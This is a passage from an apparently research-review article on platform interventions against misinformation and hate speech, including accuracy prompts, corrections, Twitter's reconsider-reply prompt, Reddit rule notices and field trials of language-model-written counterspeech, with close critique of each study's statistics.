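The absolute effects on Facebook were tiny. Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the chance of doing so again within the hour fell from about 2.19% to 2.14%. That is one fewer person sharing misinformation for every 1,750 who were due a prompt. Among all users, the reduction was 0.0038 percentage points, or one person in about 26,000. Across the 16.5 million people in the treatment group, this comes to roughly 630 fewer people sharing misinformation in that hour. (The paper's methods section describes a scale that would make these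 effects ten times smaller, but with this many users the widths of the confidence intervals fit only the larger figures.)

The Twitter effect means that someone who retweets ten links to low-quality sites a week would retweet about 29 in three weeks instead of 30.

Lin and colleagues found no significant effect on Facebook over the full three weeks, and they conclude that people need frequent reminders. The result would also fit prompts that each worked for about an hour. If all 3.2 prompts had as much effect as the first and no effect lasted beyond the hour, the share of users who posted any misinformation would fall by at most 0.012 percentage points. The estimated fall was exactly that size, but the margin of error was twice as large, so even with 33 million users the trial could not distinguish this effect from zero.

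On Twitter, the effect of several prompts a day showed no sign of fading during the campaign. The researchers do not report what happened after the advertisements stopped. If the limited-attention model is right, the effect should have ended soon afterwards, because a prompt changes only what people are thinking about, not what they believe or value.

There is reasonably good evidence from Facebook that prompts reduce misinformation in particular, rather than sharing in general. In the hour after the prompt, misinformation posts fell by 2.9% and other posts by 0.6%, a significant difference (p = 0.023). The evidence from Twitter is more mixed. Low-quality posts also fell significantly more than other posts there (p = 0.040), but the prompts did not significantly change the share of tweets that were low-quality.

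The headline Twitter result reasonably leaves out the fourth experiment, whose participants rarely shared misinformation and so had little to cut back on. Facebook users who had not recently shared misinformation did not respond either. But combining all four experiments shrinks the reduction to 0.8%, which is not significant. One of the other three experiments recruited supporters of the 2022 Canadian trucker protests and measured how often they used hashtags associated with the protest. A person who stops posting #TrudeauResign has become less politically active without becoming more accurate, although the researchers say that counting links to low-quality sites gave similar results.

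The field effects are smaller than those in surveys, where prompts typically cut the sharing of false claims by 9% or 10%. The Twitter experiments found no significant difference between the parties, although some critics had predicted that prompts would have no effect on Republicans. Prompts also seem to work outside the United States, at least for recruited participants. In *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria*, an experiment on Facebook Messenger, accuracy prompts reduced the sharing of misinformation by 2.3 percentage points, or 4.9%, while warning flags and links to related articles had no effect.

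Supporters of prompts argue that small individual effects add up, because when one person doesn't share a post, their followers can't pass it on. In simulations by Pennycook and colleagues, a 10% fall in each person's sharing reduced the number of people exposed to a false story by as much as 40%. The advertising trials did not measure exposure, so this effect has been shown only in simulations.

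### Belief, later sharing and bystanders

News coverage treated the correction experiment as evidence that correcting people doesn't work. Mosleh himself said, in the University of Exeter's *Twitter experiment finds correcting misinformation makes problem worse*, that the experiment "cautions against encouraging people to go around correcting each other online". That advice follows only if a correction's most important effect is on what its target shares next. A correction can also change whether the target and other people believe the false claim.

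Mosleh and colleagues did not measure belief, but survey experiments have. Martel and colleagues summarize these experiments as showing that corrections generally make beliefs more accurate and almost never strengthen belief in the false claim. The two findings are compatible, because a person might accept that a story was false, feel foolish and then retweet something worse.

In field studies, replies to corrections give some evidence of what users believe, but it is poor evidence because most users don't reply. In one observational study of Twitter, 73% of corrections drew no response. To increase the response rate, Martel and colleagues had their bots follow some users and like their tweets before correcting them. When the bot claimed to belong to the user's party, following and liking first raised the share of users who responded in some way, including by deleting the false post, by 6.6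 percentage points. Most of that increase, 5.2 points, came from users resisting the correction. Favorable responses rose by only 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Users who argue back may not be typical of those who read the correction and don't reply.

A much larger study of later behavior examined Community Notes, the corrections that X attaches to posts when raters who usually disagree find the note helpful. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts and compared users whose posts received a visible note with users who wrote similar posts but whose proposed notes never appeared. Over four weeks, the number of posts by corrected users did not change (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%). The quarter of users who had been posting the most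 misleading material wrote 10.2% more posts after a correction. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, though this increase was no longer significant after adjustment for multiple tests.

This study was a quasi-experiment. It left out reposts, where the earlier experiment found all of the harm, so it neither confirms nor contradicts that result. It does extend the finding about original posts from one day to four weeks, and from strangers' replies to corrections backed by the platform. Public correction does not seem to make authors more careful about what they write.

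Bystanders may still benefit, as Martel and colleagues cite evidence that people who see someone else being corrected end up with more accurate beliefs. A private message or an advertisement about accuracy can't do this, because it doesn't address any particular claim. A public reply reaches the target's followers, who can number in the thousands, so it could do more good than harm even if the target's own retweets get slightly worse for a day. How many followers see the reply depends on when it arrives. The bots replied after 11 weeks, when most people who would ever see the false post had probably already seen it, and their late replies may also have introduced the story to people who had missed it.

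## Prompts and rule notices built into platforms

A platform can step in while someone is still typing, whereas outsiders can reply only to posts that have already appeared. The bots that corrected false news on Twitter reached people about 11 weeks after the offending post. A platform can also show a message to every user without having to create accounts that might be suspended. It can enforce its own rules, while outsiders who warn people about suspension depend on the platform to act. Because a platform can record drafts that are never posted, its researchers can also count the insults that people wrote but decided not to post.

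### A pause before replying

Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a prompt that Twitter showed to people who were about to post an offensive reply. They wanted to interrupt users in a "hot state", who might write something in anger and regret it later. When users clicked "Reply", a box displayed their draft and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could edit it, delete it or post it unchanged.

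The prompt covered only English-language replies to other people. A language model trained on labeled tweets scored each draft for content such as threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. Drafts above a set score triggered the prompt, up to twice a day per user. Before the trial, annotators reviewed 1,929 tweets that met these criteria, and a majority judged the tweet toxic in 95% of cases. Because these tweets were flagged on the live platform, the 95% figure already reflects how rare insults are there.

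The trial ran for six weeks from February 26, 2021 and enrolled 219,052 users. Users entered the trial when they first wrote a draft that qualified for a prompt, and Twitter randomly assigned half of them to see prompts. Users posted 69% of the prompted drafts unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Of 100 revised tweets that the researchers compared with the original drafts, 37 were less offensive, 60 were about as offensive and three were more offensive. Roughly one prompt in six therefore led a user to cancel a draft or make it less offensive.

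Users who saw prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies during the trial, compared with 6.20 in the control group. This 6.4% reduction is only about 0.02 SD. By the power formula given earlier, a trial would need about 30,000 users per group to detect it. The total number of replies did not fall, so the prompts do not seem to have driven people away from conversations.

The overall reduction is smaller than one in six because most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. The average control user sent 6.2 offensive replies but wrote only 2.1 drafts that qualified for a prompt, presumably in part because of the daily limit. Treated users received about 1.94 prompts each. Cancellations, plus revisions that annotators no longer found offensive, would remove about 0.32 replies per user. Treated users also wrote 0.12 fewer qualifying drafts each. Together these come to 0.44 per user,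 close to the measured reduction of 0.40.

The drop in qualifying drafts is the evidence that prompts affected later behavior. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer treated users wrote a second qualifying draft and 12.9% fewer wrote five or more. Twitter called this "a broader and sustained change in user behavior", but the gap widened mainly because small differences compounded. After each of the first three drafts, treated users were about 4% less likely than control users to write another. After the fourth, the difference was less than 2%. The prompts also stayed on throughout, so the trial can't show whether people would have kept writing more carefully without them.

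A slightly smaller share of replies from people outside the trial was offensive too. Of their replies to qualifying tweets, 2.9% were offensive in the treatment group and 3.1% in the control group (p = 0.02), a difference of about two per thousand.

Katsaros and colleagues also expected people to delete fewer tweets afterwards, since they would have fewer to regret, but deletions did not change. This is weak evidence about regret, because users deleted an average of 18 tweets each and the prompts prevented fewer than one offensive reply for every two users. The trial also cannot show whether the delay or the implied criticism made the difference, since every treated user saw the same prompt.

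Prompts may work less well when they appear before people have anything to reconsider. In a survey experiment with 4,081 participants, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed people one of seven messages as they entered a simulated newsfeed. Some messages encouraged them to cool down or think carefully, but none of the seven significantly reduced engagement with harmful content. This could also be because the study measured reactions to other people's posts, which may be harder to change than one's own drafts.

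Nextdoor's *Announcing Our New Feature to Promote Kindness in Neighborhoods* (2019) reported a much larger effect from a similar prompt on the company's social network for neighbors. One in five people who saw the prompt edited their comment, "resulting in 20% fewer negative comments". The announcement does not describe a control group. Because the two figures match, the company may have counted every edit as an improvement, though on Twitter fewer than two in five edits made a tweet less offensive.

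### Rules at the top of the discussion

Some people break a forum's rules because they have never seen them. In *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (2016, updated 2019), Matias describes testing a remedy with the volunteer moderators of r/science, a Reddit forum with 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days, a bot posted the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The notice, quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, said that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and ended, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." The moderators arranged not to know which discussions had received it.

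The trial covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of staying up. The notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by an average of 70%, although some people had feared that strict rules would discourage participation.

More comments also meant more work for moderators. Suppose 100 newcomers comment without the notice and about 47 of their comments break the rules. With the notice, 170 would comment and about 67 of their comments would break the rules. That is roughly two-fifths more rule-breaking comments, even though they make up a smaller share of the total. In his first analysis of the trial, Matias (2016) found a similar pattern among all commenters, with 36% more removals in discussions that had the notice.

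The effect on participation is less certain than the effect on rule-keeping. The estimated increase in newcomer comments was 59% in the first analysis of the same kind of discussion, so the figure depends on the statistical model. Newcomer comments were also very unevenly spread, and most discussions had none. A notice reduced newcomer comments by about 65% in 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, which the later figures leave out. That notice was longer and worded differently, and 24 sessions are too few to show which difference mattered.

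Matias acknowledges that the notice may have changed who commented without changing how any individual behaved. The distinction hardly matters to a moderator, but it does to anyone who wants to know whether rules improve people's behavior. The study also counted every removed comment, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from less harassment and how much from fewer jokes.

Reddit later built a feature that checks drafts against rules written by a community's moderators. If a draft breaks a rule, the feature displays a message or blocks the post. On r/AskReddit, for example, it can block any post whose title doesn't end with a question mark. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues randomized 97,616 users who began drafting posts in 33 communities in the summer of 2023.

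| Outcome | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

Submissions fell by 13%, but the number of posts that stayed up rose by an estimated 5.8% (p = 0.03). Reddit's automatic moderator removed 35% fewer of the treated users' contributions, and other users reported them 9% less often. Many of the rules concerned format or topic, so the trial is better evidence that friction helps willing users follow instructions than that it restrains abusive users. The communities had also volunteered, and Reddit employees helped some of them write their rules.

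### Comments on either side of a threshold

Removing a comment goes further than a prompt, but a platform can't easily randomize removal without leaving threats online. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied removal on Facebook without randomizing it. Facebook uses a classifier to score comments for violence and incitement. It hides a comment that scores above one threshold, so that people see it only if they choose to display all comments. It deletes a comment that scores above a higher threshold and warns the commenter.

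The researchers used the cutoff comparison described earlier and looked for a jump in later behavior at the deletion threshold. Authors can't aim for one side of it because they don't know their scores. The complication is that Facebook doesn't delete every comment above the threshold and deletes some below it, for example after users report them. The researchers handle this with a method called fuzzy regression discontinuity:

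effect of deletion = jump in later behavior / jump in the share of comments deleted

If crossing the threshold raises the share of comments deleted from 30% to 80%, and people whose comments score just above it commit 0.06 fewer violations in the next week than those just below, then the effect of a deletion is 0.06 divided by the 0.50 rise in that share, or 0.12 fewer violations. The same correction turned the Nigerian campaign's effect on everyone assigned to it into an effect on those who saw the video. The deletion estimate applies only to borderline comments whose deletion depended on the threshold, so it can't show how people who post blatant threats respond.

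The data came from 412 million comments by American adults between June and August 2022. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deleting a comment reduced the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted by 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.59). Similar threads just below the threshold averaged 1.5 such comments. Deletion also reduced the total number of later comments by about 13, from an average of 28. Longer threads showed no significant effect, but the estimates were very imprecise.

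The next table gives the effect on authors who had no recent violations. Each row counts everything since the deletion.

| Days since deletion | Change in comments hidden or deleted (95% interval) | Change in comments and posts written (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| 14 | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.09) | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) |
| 21 | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.12) | −4.0 (−9.4 to +1.5) |
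| 28 | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) |

The first-week reduction was large relative to the averages for users just below the threshold, which were 0.23 violations and 13 comments or posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the effect on rule-breaking lasted while the effect on activity faded. The 28-day totals support a weaker claim about rule-breaking. If the first week's effect had continued at full strength, the reduction in violations would have reached about 0.47 by day 28. It reached only 0.19, so the next three weeks added less than the first. The one-week and four-week figures cover somewhat different users, because fewer had a full four weeks of data, but the shortfall is too large to ignore. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, showed similar reductions.

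Deletion also reduced violations by other people in short threads, by 0.88 per thread. The researchers suggest that it kept conversations from derailing. The effect is surprising because Facebook would normally have hidden the comments just below the deletion threshold, so deletion changed little of what other people saw. Perhaps commenters stopped arguing once Facebook had warned them, so others had less to react to.

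Hiding alone had no significant effect on threads or authors. For first-time offenders, the estimate for the following week rules out a reduction larger than about a tenth of that from deletion. Facebook hid milder comments than it deleted, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that authors respond to being notified.

### Filtering that authors don't notice

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two experiments on Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. The first, in 2022, hid comments that members had reported and that a model predicted moderators would remove. It reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, because many people had seen them before anyone reported them. The second, which began in November 2023, scored and filtered posts and comments almost as soon as users wrote them, and reduced views of offensive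 posts by 95%. Neither trial led users to visit significantly more often, write more or write less offensively.

These results are strong evidence that filtering does not bring people back or draw them into conversation. They are weaker evidence about whether filtering changes users' own offensiveness, at least in the first trial. Members in that trial wrote about one reported offensive comment per 80 people in a month, and the number varied so much between members that the trial could have missed a change of nearly half. Members also had little abuse to be shielded from. In the month before the trial, they had seen an average of only about two reported offensive comments among more than 300.

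People who see more abuse may respond differently. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The users' own posts became less toxic, and they spent less time on the platforms, which gives companies a commercial reason to hesitate over filtering. The participants were unusual in having installed an extension, but the result shows that filtering can affect behavior in some settings.

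On Nextdoor, a visible message seems to have worked better than a hidden filter. *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture* describes an experiment that randomly showed community guidelines to people joining new groups. Grüning and Katsaros cite it as evidence that a single screen of guidelines reduced the number of comments reported for review.

### Evading the detector and ignoring the prompt

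A prompt shows users which drafts a detector flags, so they may learn to disguise an insult instead of removing it. In 18 of the 100 revised tweets, the main change was to mask a swear word, for instance with asterisks. If the detector missed every masked insult, masking would account for about 0.08 of the 0.40 drop in offensive replies per Twitter user, or a fifth. Users who learned to mask insults before the prompt appeared would also appear to have written fewer offensive drafts. Even so, cancelled drafts and revisions that annotators found inoffensive could account for most of the reduction, unless people posted the cancelled insults elsewhere, such as in tweets that weren't replies, which the prompt did not cover.

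The Reddit trial offers weaker evidence of evasion. Among users who submitted a post, moderators removed 17.7% more contributions from those who had received guidance. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some users learned which words would block a post and disguised them. Another possible explanation is that guidance helped users fix faults that the automatic moderator would have rejected, so more posts reached human moderators, who could still object to them for other reasons. Total removals by moderators barely changed, and dividing them by 13% fewer submissions gives almost exactly the higher rate. The Facebook study can't settle this because it counted only the later violations that Facebook's own systems caught.

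The data provide more direct evidence on habituation. Twitter users cancelled 11% of drafts at their first prompt, whether they went on to receive no more prompts or at least four. Among those who received several, the share of drafts posted unchanged rose with each prompt. The same people became less responsive, so the decline can't be explained simply by stubborn users receiving a larger share of the later prompts. Part of the decline may still reflect success, if users had stopped writing the drafts they would once have cancelled. Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing the wording and design over time, but did not test whether this helps. Since 63% of users wrote only one qualifying draft in six weeks, the trial also provides little evidence of how most people would respond after years of prompts.

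### Who decides what to publish

Twitter funded the Twitter study and employed all three of its authors. Reddit employed two of the Reddit study's four authors, and Meta employed one of the Facebook study's three. These trials could not have happened without the companies, and employment by them doesn't make a randomized comparison wrong, but it can affect what a paper emphasizes. The Twitter paper's discussion section reports that 20% fewer treated users wrote five or more qualifying drafts, but the figure in its table is 12.9%.

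Selective publication is a more serious problem, because published trials can't reveal how many disappointing ones a company withheld. Grüning and Katsaros point out that most public evidence about such features comes from corporate blog posts and press interviews with few experimental details. Their own null results show that unfavorable findings are sometimes published, and Katsaros also led the Twitter study. Matias avoided the problem by working with volunteer moderators and publishing his analysis plan in advance. Public registration also helps outsiders check for missing results, because they can see when a trial is due to end. The registry entry for *Timely Feedback and Toxic Communication* (2025), a trial that Stockholm University researchers planned for users of an online collaboration platform, lists an end date of February 12, 2026.

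## Replies written by language models

Almost all the messages described so far were scripts that researchers or companies wrote in advance, with at most a name or a link to fill in. A script takes little effort to send, but it can't respond to what the target said. A man who complains that Muslims never support Christians gets the same sentence about hurtful words as a man who uses a slur about a musician. People who write their own counterspeech can respond to what each post says, but they can't keep up with the volume, and reading hate for hours can harm them. Large language models can write a new reply to any post within seconds, so they seemed likely to combine the reach of a script with the relevance of a personal answer.

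Bär and colleagues suggest that a tailored reply might work better because some people don't realize why a post is offensive, and explaining why may change their behavior for longer than just objecting. A relevant reply also shows the author that somebody has read the post, and varied replies look less like spam. Language models had already persuaded people in other settings, including long conversations about conspiracy theories.

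There were also reasons to doubt that such replies would work. A single public reply involves much less contact than a conversation. Bär and colleagues cite evidence that people recognize machine-written text more easily when it is tailored, and those who recognize it may feel deceived and refuse to change.

### Scripts and a model compared on X

The researchers ran a preregistered trial on X between June 7 and July 26, 2024. They searched for posts containing slurs or words such as "Muslim", "Nazi" and "parasite", and read the results to pick out the hateful ones. They then randomly assigned 2,778 users who had written such posts to five groups. One group received no reply. The other four received either an appeal to empathy or a warning about consequences, each either taken from a set of five scripts or written by Llama 3 70B, an open model made by Meta.

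The scripted warnings said that people could lose jobs and relationships over hateful posts. For the tailored replies, the researchers instructed the model to consider why the post was harmful, and then either how its victims might feel or what might happen to its author. It had to answer in two or three short, respectful sentences. The researchers checked the tone of every reply and posted it from an account they ran by hand. These accounts had unisex English names and were at least three months old. To make them look like ordinary users' accounts, the researchers also posted remarks about sunsets and reposted NASA and ESPN from them.

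The analysis covers 2,664 users. It leaves out 99 accounts that went private or that X suspended, and 15 people who opted out when the researchers told them about the experiment afterwards. Two weeks after the reply, the researchers checked whether each user had deleted the original post. They also collected up to 100 of the user's posts from those two weeks, counted the hateful ones with a classifier and compared their average toxicity with that of posts from the two weeks before. The table gives the averages before any statistical adjustment.

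| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Scripted empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Model-written empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Scripted warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Model-written warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

After adjustment for earlier behavior and account features, two differences from the control group were statistically significant. Users who received the scripted warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts (p = 0.022), a reduction of about 11%. Users who received an empathetic reply written by a model were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post (p = 0.0345). Neither kind of model-written reply significantly increased hateful posts or toxicity.

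### Why "may backfire" is as far as the data go

Four kinds of reply and three outcomes make 12 comparisons with the control group. None is significant under the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by 12 to give 0.0042; the smallest p-value is about five times that. A more lenient correction, which limits only the expected share of false positives among the significant results, also leaves nothing significant. If no reply had any effect and the tests were independent, a trial like this would still produce two or more results below the usual threshold about 12% of the time. The benefit of the scripted warning is therefore as uncertain as the harm from model-written empathy.

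The trial also gives little reason to blame the model for that harm, because scripted empathetic replies lowered deletions by almost as much (2.62 points, p = 0.055). If the decline is real, something common to both kinds of empathetic reply is more likely to have caused it. Perhaps some people who would have quietly deleted a post leave it up after a stranger objects, so as not to seem to back down.

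The evidence that model-written replies do worse than scripted ones comes from six direct comparisons, two of which were significant. Users who received the model-written warning posted 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received the scripted one (p = 0.032). Toxicity rose by 2.80 points more after model-written empathy than after scripted empathy (p = 0.048). Neither result remains significant after correction for six tests, and the first also loses significance in a statistical model that allows for different effects on paying subscribers (p = 0.107). The toxicity gap was 6.75 points before adjustment, so differences between the users in the two groups seem to account for more than half of it. Even a secure result would not show backfire, because these tests compare model-written replies with scripted ones.

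Bär and colleagues' trial could easily have missed a benefit smaller than about 0.17 SD, or roughly four percentage points in deletions. They divided their sample into five groups of around 530, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, before any gain from adjustment. They nevertheless think low statistical power is unlikely to explain why they found no benefit, because their sample was larger than those of earlier trials.

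The trial on X would have detected a large increase in deletions. The researchers based their scripts on the 2021 trial in which empathy raised deletions by 8.4 points, and a second trial by largely the same team found an increase of 3.6 points. The p-value for scripted empathy on X implies a 95% confidence interval from about 5.3 points fewer deletions to 0.1 points more, which excludes both earlier results. Since people wrote those scripts, language models can't explain the failure to repeat the earlier success.

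### How tailored the replies were

The trial compared generic replies written by people with tailored replies written by a model, so it can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of machine authorship. Separating them would require another group that received either tailored replies from people or generic replies from the model.

The replies were also barely tailored to the user. The model saw the post but not the surrounding conversation or anything else the user had written. Bär and colleagues publish three of its warnings as examples, and all three mention damage to the user's reputation, two of them in identical words. One, replying to a post that called the investor Bill Ackman a parasite, warned of "potential legal repercussions", which few people would take seriously. An empathetic reply to "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI" said that the label disrespects the victims of the real Nazis.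 Both posts were crude attacks on public figures, and people who write such posts may not think a lecture about hate speech applies to them.

Other research suggests that this sameness is common. In *Debunking with Dialogue?*, Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević prompted GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral to answer conspiracy theories using strategies from psychology, and found that the replies were often generic and repetitive.

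More context might improve a model's replies, but not reliably. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 ways of producing replies to toxic comments in political forums on Reddit. In some, the model also received the two preceding messages, ten of the commenter's earlier posts or a summary of the commenter's style and interests. In others, the researchers trained it further on Reddit conversations or examples of counterspeech. Recruited raters found replies more persuasive than the generic version when the model was given just the conversation and the commenter's history. Many of the other combinations did no better, and some did worse. The model, Llama 2 13B, was small and already old. The raters were also judging replies to somebody else, so the study provides little evidence of how the commenters would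 have reacted.

### Tailoring without criticism

In *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) used tailored replies to start friendly exchanges rather than to reprimand people. They wanted people who tweet about sports, entertainment or lifestyle to see more reliable news, because they thought too little news was a bigger problem than false news. Their two-week trial began on January 19, 2023, and covered 28,457 American Twitter users.

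When a user in a treatment group tweeted about one of these topics, one of 28 bots replied, at most once a day. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, wrote an opening remark to suit the tweet, such as "He's the best player in the league" under a tweet about a baseball pitcher. The rest of the reply was fixed text that linked to the relevant section of a reliable news outlet and suggested following the outlet's account. Half the bots had women's names and photographs, and half had men's. Their profiles said that university researchers ran them.

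Among everyone assigned, users in the female-bot group liked more posts from news outlets than users in the control group did, and users in the male-bot group followed more outlets. Among people who received at least one reply, both groups followed about 0.7 more news accounts, on an average of 14. All the effects were below 0.1 standard deviations. Users did not share more news, and they did not post or like more political content. The increase in liking appeared only among people who already tweeted about politics, who were not the people the researchers most wanted to reach.

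More than a third of the users in the trial tweeted nothing that could have triggered a reply during those two weeks, which diluted the effect. The result on following is also less reliable than one would expect from a trial this large, because Twitter's data service returned incomplete lists and Askari and colleagues had full records for only 11,254 users. The bots sent 28,211 replies and received 241 answers, fewer than one per hundred. No group received the link without the opening remark, so the trial can't show whether tailoring added anything.

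### What the audience does

An automated reply to a hateful post may matter more to other readers than to the post's author. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) tested this in Poland with a bot that replied to posts on X attacking Ukrainian refugees and whose profile identified it as a bot. Four times a day between August 24 and September 19, 2023, the researchers used a classifier to find hateful posts from the previous four hours and randomly assigned each post to receive a reply or no reply. GPT-4 wrote each reply using summaries of the three most relevant articles from a collection of 23 that the researchers had verified. A person then approved or rejected the reply.

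The bot replied to 753 hateful posts, and the researchers compared these with 729 that received no reply. They measured new likes per new view over about a week. On original posts that gained at least ten views, this rate fell by 23%, from 3.5 likes per hundred views to 2.7. On original posts with at least 100 views, which matter more because more people see them, it fell by 8%, which was not significant. The bot had no significant effect on likes when the hateful post was itself a reply.

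Even the 23% figure is less certain than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.027 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.054. The groups may also have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent. Reviewers rejected 406 of 1,282 draft replies. They rejected 238 because the post wasn't hateful, a check they could also apply to control posts. They rejected the other 168 because the reply was poor, off-topic, controversial or false. Control posts had no draft replies to review, so these 168 rejections removed posts only from the treatment group.

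Other users also replied more to posts that the bot had answered. On original posts with at least ten views, their replies rose from 3.2 to 8.1 per thousand views, a much larger and more certain change than the fall in likes. Podolak and colleagues don't know who wrote these replies or which side they took. The median number of views was slightly lower in the treatment group, so there is no sign that the extra replies spread the hateful posts further. The trial measured only how the audience responded, not whether the people who posted hate deleted their posts or wrote fewer hateful ones.

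The fall in likes matches what Gennaro and colleagues found when people sent empathetic replies by hand. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, offer some clues to why readers might like a post less and talk about it more. They recruited 52 people aged 18 to 27 who said they opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet about it. Each participant read eight hateful posts on a site built to resemble Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer platform. Each post was followed by a reply that GPT-5 had written for "Civilbot", a bot labelled as part of the platform.

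Participants rated the bot's credibility at 3.33 out of 5 but the strength of its reasons at only 2.84. In interviews, they described four reactions:

- Guidance: a good reply gave them arguments to use and made it easier to join in.
- Substitution: a good reply meant they no longer needed to speak, and some preferred just to like it.
- Discouragement: a weak reply made them doubt that they could do better.
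- Stepping in: a weak reply annoyed them into writing their own. One participant said the bot "missed the point, and I couldn't resist correcting it".

The second and fourth reactions make it harder to judge a bot by how much discussion follows. Fewer people might object after an excellent reply than after a bad one. That could explain some of the additional replies in Poland, although angry supporters of the hateful posts could explain them equally well.

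Participants rated replies that used facts and reasoning more highly than replies that appealed to emotion. Several found sympathy from software hollow, and one objected that "it's just typing words" when the bot wrote that it stood with a group. But the kind of reply made no significant difference to participants' confidence in countering hate or their willingness to take part. The average changes in both were small, and since nobody saw a hateful post without a reply, the study can't show that the bot caused them. It also leaves out readers who agreed with the hateful posts or had no opinion, whose likes would most affect how far a post spreads.

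### What a stronger model would change

Research since 2025 appears to include no newer field trial of model-written replies to hateful posts. Hemphill and colleagues published a study in 2026, but they used prepared replies. Foote and colleagues also published in 2026, but their chatbot trial ended in April 2024. The field results for model-written replies therefore come from GPT-2, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are far weaker than the models of 2026. These results can't show how well a current model would do, but some suspected causes of failure depend much more on the model than others do.

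The clearest benefit of a stronger model would be accuracy. Such a model should be better at telling hatred from crude political insults, and should write fewer replies that miss the point or invent facts. In Poland, the chosen classifier flagged no innocent posts in the researchers' own test, yet at least 19% of the posts for which GPT-4 drafted a reply turned out not to be hateful. Fewer such mistakes would save reviewers' time and spare people undeserved rebukes. Better accuracy might also improve results, but poor accuracy can't explain why the replies failed on X, where people had checked every post and every reply.

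Bär and colleagues suspect that users recognized the model's style and resented it, but they did not measure this, and the scripted replies also sound unnatural, with lines such as "Together, we can build a kinder world". A newer model might write more natural replies, especially with more context and looser instructions, but the choice of model may matter less than the instructions. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no difference in quality from Llama 3, and Wang and colleagues' participants still complained about formulaic, "AI-like" replies from GPT-5.

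Better writing also won't help if readers object to the sender being a machine. Bär and colleagues cite research in which people valued empathy less when they believed it came from a machine. If a bot's profile identifies it as a bot, as the Polish one's did, readers will know what it is however naturally it writes. A more capable model could avoid that reaction only by passing for a person.

Stronger models make it practical to go beyond a single reply and answer users who object, but this longer contact may not be enough to reduce toxicity. Foote and colleagues found no significant fall in users' toxicity in the month after conversations with a chatbot.

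Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile since the earlier trials, leaving users with less to fear from posting hate. This would help explain why scripted empathy stopped working, and *X under Musk's leadership* reports substantial hate there after the company changed hands. Empathetic replies also seemed to work less well on subscribers to X Premium, whose posts X promotes. Model-written empathy increased subscribers' hateful posts relative to its effect on other users (p = 0.012), although this is one of many subgroup tests. Still, a more hostile X can't be the whole explanation, because the celebrity campaign in Nigeria reduced hate posts on the same platform only a few months earlier.

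In some recent work, the model only helps people write replies that they send themselves. *The role of AI in counterspeech*, a report by the German research institute bidt, suggests that such tools could help inexperienced users decide whether to respond and what to say. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) explores this in a small user study, and warns that model-written drafts may make everyone's replies sound alike. Each reply would come from a real person with a history and friends on the platform, but readers may still dismiss it if it sounds like a machine.

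## AI fact-checks and AI-written notes on X

Language models also correct posts on X in two ways without sending the author an uninvited reply. Some write notes that appear beneath a misleading post for every reader once human raters approve them. Others answer users who ask in public whether a post is true. Both operate on a far larger scale than any trial of model-written replies to hate. The evidence for the notes is also better, although most of it predates AI-written notes.

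### How raters who disagree decide

Volunteers write Community Notes, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. If X simply averaged these ratings, whichever political side had more raters would decide which posts to correct. The algorithm instead looks for agreement among people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. It fits one equation to all the ratings:

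rating = μ + g + h + (v × s)

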